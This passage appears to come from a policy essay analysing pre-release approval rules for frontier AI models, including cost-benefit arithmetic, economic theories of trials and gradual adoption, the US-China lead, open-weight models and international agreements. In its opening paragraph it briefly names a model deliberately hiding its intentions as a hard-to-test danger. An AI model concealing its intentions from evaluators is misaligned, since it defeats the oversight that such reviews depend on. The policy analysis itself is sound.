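A legislature could let the reviewer veto a model only for dangers on which independent teams get similar test results, such as breaking into practice networks, and require testing without a pass mark for the rest. As the tests improved, the reviewer could ask for the power to refuse models on new grounds. This would reduce false refusals, but the least understood dangers, such as a model deliberately hiding its intentions, would stay outside the veto longest.

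Learning from experience is also much riskier with AI if the first failure is a catastrophe. Congress was able to strengthen the drug laws in 1938 and 1962 because the earlier disasters had ended. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape, and that this may justify stricter rules from the start.

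## What waiting costs and what it buys

Even if the reviewer never makes a mistake, a review makes people wait for safe models they could already be using. If she wrongly refuses a safe model, they lose all its benefits, and if she approves a harmful one, other people suffer the damage. She could rule out either error by approving everything or refusing everything, so the case for a review depends on how much harm the delay and each kind of error would do.

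### Adding up the costs

Compared with releasing a model at once, the expected gain from a pass gate is roughly

*gain* = *psL* − (1 − *p*)*fV* − *db*

The first term is the harm prevented, where *p* is the chance that the model is harmful, *s* is the chance that the tests catch a harmful model, and *L* is the loss avoided by stopping it. The second term is the cost of refusing safe models, where *f* is the share of safe models that the reviewer refuses and *V* is the value of a safe model. The last term is the cost of a delay of *d* months at *b* a month.

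Suppose the tests catch 60% of harmful models, each of which would do $500 billion of damage. Suppose also that the reviewer refuses 10% of safe models, each worth $40 billion, and takes two months, at a cost of $3 billion a month.

| Chance that the model is harmful | Harm prevented | Cost of false refusals | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6.0 billion | $3.9 billion | $6.0 billion | −$3.9 billion |
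| 3.3% | $9.9 billion | $3.9 billion | $6.0 billion | About zero |
| 5% | $15.0 billion | $3.8 billion | $6.0 billion | $5.2 billion |

Two people who agree on every other number could still disagree about requiring proof of safety before release, because one puts the danger at 2% and the other at 5%, and current tests can't show which is right.

The size of the worst loss matters just as much. If a harmful model would do $50 trillion of damage, the gate covers its cost once the chance of harm reaches about 1 in 3,000. Someone who believes the damage would be that large can support a gate even if they think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

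The example overstates the cost of a false refusal because it treats every refusal as permanent. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the month after the model it shelved was due. If a false refusal typically cost three months of benefits, or $9 billion, the gate would break even at a 2.3% chance of harm.

The reviewer can also change the pass mark. A stricter one catches more harmful models but also refuses more safe ones. Suppose a stricter mark raises the share of harmful models caught from 60% to 70%. If a model has a 5% chance of being harmful, this prevents another $2.5 billion of damage on average, so it is worthwhile as long as the false refusal rate rises by less than about 6.6 percentage points. If the chance is 2%, the rate can rise by only about 2.6 points. A reviewer should therefore be stricter with a model that looks dangerous from the start than with a small update to a familiar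 one.

A reviewer may not weigh these effects evenly. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) shows that a regulator who cares about consumers but ignores companies' profits will be too cautious, and may ban products without evidence of harm even when allowing them would be better. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares authorization, liability and later withdrawal of products, and concludes that regulators should be lenient whenever they use authorization. That advice makes most sense when products can be effectively withdrawn, so it is a poor guide to models whose weights the developer will publish.

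### How a broad test changes the result

A broad test can prevent more kinds of harm, but reviewers will make more mistakes and take longer. Suppose the model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe also has a separate 10% chance of doing $60 billion of economic or political damage. Reviewers catch only 30% of these cases because the forecasts are poor. With more grounds for refusal, they now refuse 20% of safe models, and the forecasts and hearings lengthen the review to five months.

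The broad test's extra catches are worth $1.8 billion on average, but its false refusals cost $6.8 billion and its delay costs $15 billion. It therefore produces a loss of $5 billion, compared with a gain of $5.2 billion from the narrow test. The economic or political damage would have to be about $400 billion, instead of $60 billion, for the broad test to do as well as the narrow one.

The result is very different if evaluators can test for the added harm quickly, as with encouraging self-harm. Suppose the chance is still 10% and the cost $60 billion, but evaluators catch 60% of cases, refuse 11% of safe models and need no extra time. The gain rises to about $8.9 billion, more than with the narrow test alone. Legislators should therefore consider each added ground separately instead of choosing between a narrow test and one that covers every ground.

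Conditions of approval can be expensive too. At $3 billion a month, giving employers and unions six months' notice before release would cost $18 billion, more than the $15 billion of catastrophic harm that the review prevents on average. The notice would give workers time to prepare, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

### Why developers test too little

A developer could make the same calculation and hold its model back voluntarily, but often won't, for reasons Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) explain in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

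They imagine one developer, *N* identical households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI model to everyone or only to a trial group. In the second, it looks at what happened and either releases the model widely or withdraws it. A user gets some benefit, minus any harm the model does to her directly, such as manipulating her into bad decisions. Her use also does a little harm to every household, for example by helping to polarize politics.

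Let *g* be the user's expected net benefit and *h* the expected harm that one user's activity does to each household. The developer can charge *g*, since that is what the product is worth to the user. In one version of the theory, the developer suffers the same harm as a household, and in another it suffers none. In the first version, the developer releases the model immediately if *g* is at least *h*. Immediate release is worthwhile for society only if *g* is at least (*N* + 1)*h*, because everyone else suffers the harm too.

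Suppose there are 1,000 households, and each user gains a net benefit of $100 but causes an expected harm of 20 cents to every household. The developer earns $100 from each user and suffers only 20 cents of the harm, so it releases the model to everyone. Society would be better off with a trial first, because each user does about $200 of harm in total, twice what she gains.

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic about the harm than other people are. The gap widens further if users don't notice the harm. Someone who doesn't realize that a chatbot is weakening her memory will pay full price for it, so sales don't fall and the developer gets no warning.

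The chance that a trial reveals the harm rises with the number of people in it, but each additional person adds less. On one plausible curve, if a trial of 10,000 people is certain to reveal the harm, a trial of 2,500 has a 50% chance and a trial of 100 has a 10% chance. Since each tester also exposes everyone else to some harm, the best trial may be too small to guarantee an answer. A developer that ignores most of that harm will run trials too rarely and recruit too many testers when it does run one.

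Developers sometimes run trials without a law requiring them. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They recall that when they first presented their theory, people often thought such restraint implausible. The theory predicts restraint when enough of the harm would fall on the developer. Project Glasswing is much weaker evidence that developers will be careful about harms that fall mostly on other people.

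### Why testing needs approval, and approval needs testing

If the law required only a trial, the developer could ignore the results. If the trial lowered the estimate of harm from 20 cents per household to 15, each user would still do about $150 of harm for a $100 benefit, but the developer would want to sell anyway.

If the law required only approval, the reviewer would have to decide using the original estimate. She would refuse the model, and nobody would learn that the true figure was, say, 5 cents, which would have made the model worth about $50 per user to society.

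Guerreiro and colleagues therefore combine the two. When a model's harm is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release to the best trial size, then uses the results to approve the model or withdraw it. In their theory, this produces the best possible outcome for society.

Economists normally suggest a tax equal to the harm. This works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects a small bill, or none if it believes its model is harmless. The regulator could charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. But it would also need to know what the developer believed to get the size of the trial right, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

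A limit on users avoids this problem. When a trial is needed, even the most pessimistic developer in the theory wants at least as many testers as society does, so every developer stops at the limit. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

Taxes on harm, like lawsuits, also deter a developer less once the damage exceeds what it can pay, so it might release a harmful model even if it agreed with the regulator about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax charged in advance leads to the right final decision on release when both sides agree about the risk, although the trial can still be too large. Limiting the number of users works regardless of how much money the developer has.

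In the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro and colleagues found approval insufficient because developers would still build models that were too risky. They preferred to combine required trials with liability. In a revision dated September 2024, they paired trials with approval but called the result second best, for the same reason. A regulator could threaten to refuse any model that was more innovative than it should be, but once the developer had spent the money and built something useful, the regulator would do better to approve it, and the developer would know this in advance.

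The 2026 version assumes the developer has already designed the model, so it leaves out the choice of how risky a model to build. The stronger result, which depends on that simplification, supports testing and approving a finished model, but it doesn't show that a rule on release would stop a company from developing a dangerous model and using it internally.

Figueroa and colleagues give another reason to think that the threat of a ban would make companies investigate their products. In their theory, regulators can fine a company only for proven harms. If regulators allow products with unknown risks, a company has nothing to gain from looking for harm and risks a fine if it finds any. If regulators may ban such products, the company has a reason to produce evidence, provided the fines aren't so large that staying on the market would be worthless to it. The regulator in their theory acts only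 after the product is on sale, but the same incentive should exist before release.

### Damage that can't be undone

A trial helps only if people can still act on the results. If the first release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues would approve a model only when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, based on the evidence available before release. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first offer the model from its own servers, while it can still decide against publishing them.

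Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider how quickly a whole economy should adopt a new technology that might cause a disaster. Disasters here include mass unemployment and disinformation that harms democracy, as well as cyberattacks. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one.

Before a disaster, an industry should adopt the technology only if

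*today's gain* > *μλη* × *lasting loss*

Here *μ* is the current estimate of the chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which that disaster would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the industry would be stuck. In their example these start at 20%, 5% and 50%. Their product is 0.5%, so the gain in the first year would have to exceed 0.5% of the lasting loss.

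Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated risk of one. Under these assumptions, it falls from 20% to about 13% after ten years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt the new technology first, and the others should follow as the estimate falls. If output grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology, compared with 2% with the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60.

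Acemoglu and Lensman reach the surprising conclusion that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison.

The 60-year figure depends heavily on how much people value the future. Acemoglu and Lensman discount it at 4% a year. At that rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage, and damage that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times the first year's. With a discount rate of 5%, the 500 would fall to about 83. Acemoglu and Lensman don't treat their example as a forecast and warn readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

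The result depends on other assumptions. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster progress is a reason to adopt it sooner, though still gradually. If regulators can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few industries use the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to that last assumption. If people can discover a technology's harms only by using it, they learn nothing about those harms by waiting. For example, a technology might bring benefits of 10 in each of two years but have a 40% chance of doing damage of 30 a year. The expected result in the first year is a loss of 2. If people can stop once they see the damage, they also have a 60% chance of gaining 10 in the second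 year, so the expected gain over both years is 4. If they can't stop, they lose an average of 2 each year and shouldn't start.

The two theories apply to different parts of an approval test. Evaluators can learn in a laboratory whether a model breaks into computer networks, and the damage from a real attack might be permanent, so it makes sense to wait for their results. They can learn much less about layoffs before employers start using the model, which is a reason to prefer a gradual release. Harms that people can discover only through use and can't then undo are the hardest to handle. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyzes a similar difficulty for merger regulators, who get the useful information after the activity has begun, when stopping it is expensive.

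Neither theory gives much support to a review in which nobody runs tests. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, two months without a disaster would lower the 20% estimate only to about 19.9%, so almost all the value of a two-month review has to come from what evaluators do during it.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that companies that bear only part of a technology's damage adopt it too early, and perhaps in the wrong order, since a social media company could profit from spreading disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. One remedy they propose is to ban the technology temporarily in the most dangerous industries and let the rest use it, rather than hold it back from everyone. For a frontier model, this would mean approving sales to design studios before sales to power companies, whereas an all-or-nothing approval would keep the model from both until it passed.

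### Whose losses count

These theories mostly don't address the argument about economic safety. Guerreiro and colleagues add up everyone's gains and losses and assume that the government can compensate the losers without wasting any money. Supporters of a narrow test promise the same compensation, but Congress hasn't enacted it.

A reviewer has to decide how much each person's loss matters. Consider a model that would save employers $40 billion and cost workers $30 billion in wages. If every dollar counts equally, the model has a net benefit of $10 billion and refusing it is a mistake. But if a dollar lost by a worker counts twice as much as one gained by an employer, the model does $20 billion of net harm and should not be approved. Reviewers could therefore agree on every test result and forecast and still disagree about whether the model was safe.

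The theories don't fit catastrophes well either. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm to society grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. That assumption is reasonable for political polarization, but not for an epidemic that a single tester could start. They mention red teaming, which could come before any trial with customers, but leave it out of their calculations.

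They also have only one developer. Figueroa and colleagues consider several companies competing for a market that one of them will win. Each spends less on investigating harm than a monopolist would, because it could lose the lead by doing so, although together they may spend more. Competition also changes the benefit of requiring approval. If customers can buy an equally good model elsewhere, they lose little while they wait for the one under review. But if that other model is just as dangerous and its developer doesn't need approval, the review prevents little harm.

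## Whether an approval rule would hand the lead to rivals

Opponents of an approval rule say it would favor China over the United States, large AI companies over small ones, and closed models over open-weight ones, whose developers publish the weights. Each claim could be true without the others. For instance, a rule that exempted small companies could still reduce the United States' lead over China.

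### How large the American lead is

The usual argument for racing China starts with R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, the argument is that R1 showed China could match the best American models, so the United States has to race harder because losing would be disastrous.

By late 2026, most estimates put China clearly behind, though not by much. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives American developers a lead of six to nine months. Amodei says they are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead," in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The gap nearly disappears on some tests, such as the outside version of GDPval, where Moonshot's model almost ties the American leaders.

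The gap in computing power is much wider. Wang says the United States has about seven times as much as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI examined one of China's largest AI sites. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and from that estimated how many Huawei chips were running inside. Those chips had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

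The 7% figure compares two sites, not two countries. The gap in production is even wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. China's total computing power is closer to America's than that ratio suggests, because Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips that they stockpiled, smuggled in or rented abroad.

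Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its chips while American companies could not. If the United States had nine times China's computing power and five American companies split it equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's.

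### How much China learns from American models

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company might send an American chatbot a million programming questions and train its own model to give similar replies, which is cheaper than developing that ability from scratch. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms."

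People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters (November 2026), in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals," quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic blames distillation and evasion of export controls for China's ability to follow so closely, and says stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

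Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes a November push by Washington and American AI companies to block distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips together. He puts the US lead at nine months, up from a previous three to six months. If the lead keeps growing, Anthropic's view will look stronger, although it will be hard to separate the effects of distillation and chips.

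How much of China's progress comes from distillation matters for an approval rule because Chinese companies can't distill an American model until it is released. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. An official who thinks distillation explains most of China's progress therefore can't consistently claim that every month of American delay lets China catch up by a full month.

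### How much of the lead a review would use up

Suppose American models now reach customers nine months before equally good Chinese ones, and a new law makes every American model wait for a review. The remaining lead depends on how long the review takes and how much Chinese progress relies on American releases.

| Length of review | Lead left if China doesn't depend on US releases | If half of any US delay also delays China | If all of it does |
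|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 months | 8.5 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months |
| 5 months | 4 months | 6.5 months | 9 months |

If the lead were only six months, a five-month broad review could reduce it to one month, while a 30-day narrow review would leave at least five months.

These losses don't accumulate, provided the developer can keep working on its next model during the review. Each model then arrives three months late. The delays would add up if the developer had to stop all development during each review. A company that took four months to build each model and then waited three would fall three months further behind every seven months, and would lose a nine-month lead in 21 months.

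Developers can't launch a public chatbot in China until officials accept its filing. A lead measured from release dates already includes the time this takes, so counting it again to offset the delay from an American review would be wrong. The Chinese rule also exempts research and internal use, so it does little to slow development.

Sexton would apply his review to any developer releasing a frontier model in the United States, so it would also bind Chinese companies that wanted to sell there. China would gain mainly in other countries. A bank in Brazil, for example, might sign a contract with a Chinese company while American models were under review. Congress could let American developers sell abroad during the review, but if a model could help someone build a weapon, customers abroad could misuse it too.

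Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that safety rules would barely affect the race. It estimated that the disclosure and testing laws then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training, and outside audits perhaps another 1%. With those added costs, an American company that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times larger. This estimate is a poor guide to the effect of an approval rule, because the bills it covered couldn't keep a finished model off the market for months.

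The essay also argues that China expects to trail in models for years and hopes to win by putting slightly weaker ones to work sooner in factories, schools and drones. This argument is more useful for judging a broad test. A review for cyberattack and pathogen risks affects a few developers and has little effect on ordinary businesses. But a reviewer who held back models because they would replace workers would slow the use of AI across the economy, where China most hopes to get ahead.

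### Why a six-week delay shrinks to three days

Anthropic has already deliberately postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that, in his group's modeling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities across AI as a whole by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

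The delay has so little effect because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, its existing models can still write code for them, and the chips set aside for pretraining can do other work. When pretraining begins in January, it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November, so the model should be somewhat better than one started earlier. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research.

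A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post suspected the pause might be part of Anthropic's normal cycle, with the company moving its chips to a later stage of training. Amodei says the main purpose of the pause was to improve security and alignment. The company could achieve both even if the pause hardly slowed its research.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to study a rule that made companies wait before using each new AI model for research. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because each late model also slows work on its successors. Even the 60-day wait adds only about four months, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

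Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a policy can slow AI development only by reducing inputs such as computing power and labor, or by making companies use them less efficiently. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself.

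An approval rule that applied only at release would cost developers some revenue, which helps pay for chips and researchers, but their laboratories could keep working. The rule would therefore do little to reduce the American lead in research, and it would also add little time to make AI safer. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares stopping only dangerous deployments to driving toward a cliff and braking at the edge. He also points out that someone could steal a company's research even if the company never released a model.

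People who want more time would need rules that restrict training and internal use, and the objection about China is much stronger against those rules. Parrack thinks the United States can adopt them without losing its lead because of its advantage in computing power. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risk very small, and he rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

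### Small companies

A $1 million audit is trivial for the largest developers, but it would take 5% of a startup's $20 million budget. Waiting could cost the startup more. If it spent $4 million a month and couldn't sell its only model during a three-month review, it would need another $12 million from investors.

S. 2938 exempts only developers below a computing threshold, which a small company could cross. Anthropic's framework also has a financial test that would exempt most startups. Sexton would have the law require that compliance not be so burdensome that it deters responsible competitors.

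Critics say large companies support regulation because they can afford to comply and their competitors can't. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that a company bends the rules to suit itself, because it supports regulation. Anthropic's own framework is evidence against the simplest version of this charge, because it would regulate Anthropic and exempt startups.

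Large companies could still benefit in other ways. In June, Anthropic promised to give the government staff and computing power to help with testing, which a startup could not match. If evaluators were short of both, they might finish Anthropic's reviews first. A reviewer who approved a model only for a few trusted customers might choose large banks and leave small software firms waiting. Westover describes a different kind of capture, in which companies persuade reviewers to accept weak safety arguments and then continue dangerous work with official approval. A large company with dozens of specialists would probably be better at this than a startup.

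An exemption could also let through a dangerous model built by a small company, perhaps by distilling a larger one. The early capability test suggested above could catch such a model without putting every startup through a full review, and a levy on the largest companies could make the test free for small ones. Startups would still have to wait for the result, so the test would need a deadline of a week or two.

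### Open-weight models

Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in June and bring it back with a new filter because it runs the model on computers it controls. If it had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the old version. The company could have released a safer version, but the people it most wanted to stop would have had no reason to install it.

A government could order websites to delete a model's published weights, but websites usually recognize banned files by a digital fingerprint, which changes completely if someone alters a single number in the weights. People could also exchange copies privately. Because published weights are hard to withdraw, a reviewer who approves publication has to allow for tools and attacks that don't exist yet. A model that is harmless today might become dangerous in two years if someone connects it to much better software.

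A fair reviewer would therefore be stricter with open-weight models, and some that could have passed as closed products would fail. That would be a loss, because small companies and universities can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own computers, and no supplier can raise the price or cut them off.

Refusing an American open-weight model might also do little good. The strongest open-weight models already come from China, and an American law can't stop a foreign company from publishing weights. Congress could ban American cloud companies from running a refused model, but that would hinder businesses much more than a criminal who has his own chips.

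A reviewer could ask how much danger a new model adds to what people can already download. If an equally capable Chinese model is available, refusing to approve an American one protects almost nobody. But if every country reasoned this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. The case for strict review of open-weight models is strongest when the new model is clearly ahead of every published one. Even then, refusal may give hospitals and power companies only some months to prepare before a foreign developer catches up.

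### Deadlines, shared tests and chip exports

A deadline for each review is the simplest protection against losing the lead. With a 30-day limit and a single 30-day extension, an American company would know that a review that ended in approval would delay it by no more than two months.

Mutual recognition could keep delays from adding up across countries. Britain and the United States could agree to accept each other's tests for hacking ability, so that a developer is tested only once. Aviation authorities already rely on each other's work, but after the two 737 MAX crashes European regulators did their own review and cleared the plane to fly about two months later than the Americans did. Recognition lasts only as long as each country trusts the other's evaluators. Countries would also find it much easier to agree on recognizing a narrow test than a broad one, since no American government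 is likely to accept China's judgment of what is politically safe.

The moratorium bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate would restrict chip exports to press other countries to pass similar laws. From the day it became law, the government would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. Because those laws go far beyond approving AI products, probably no country has all of them, so Britain and Japan would lose access along with China. The United States wouldn't have them either when the ban began.

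The ban would give other governments a strong reason to act, because Nvidia makes far more chips than Huawei. But the same bill would stop American companies from building or upgrading data centers. If China started with a ninth of America's computing power and increased it by half every year while America's stayed the same, China would catch up in about five and a half years. The plan therefore depends on Congress ending the moratorium long before then, or on China being unable to make enough chips of its own.

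Amodei would keep building in the United States and restrict China's access to chips. Mowshowitz supports three export-control bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Export policy could easily matter more to the race than an approval rule. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten cited an estimate that selling China advanced chips could leave America adding about twice as much computing power as China, rather than 10 to 30 times as much. A government that fears losing its lead to China should therefore put restricting those sales ahead of avoiding a 30-day review.

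### An agreement with China

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. *America First* questions whether the United States needs to wait for such an effort, arguing that no other country can produce a frontier model.

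The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios (September 2026) in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions." Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in "The AI arms race has a new front." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) found no written statement that included that agreement, it reported in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI." None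 of these accounts mentions approving models before release.

The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on both tasks. This would be a sensible first step toward mutual recognition, because the institutes would have to compare their tests before either government could rely on the other's results.

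On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact," that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. His office's statement, "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI," says Britain will pursue the compact through its 2027 G20 presidency. The independent checks could just as easily become voluntary audits as a shared review before release. "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law. If other governments also wait for an agreement before they legislate, none of them will have a working review to offer as a model.

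An agreement to test models before release would be easier to verify than one to slow down research. When a Chinese company launched a model, American evaluators could buy access, repeat the agreed tests, and compare their results with the ones China had reported. Chinese evaluators could do the same with American models, but neither side could check a secret training run that way.
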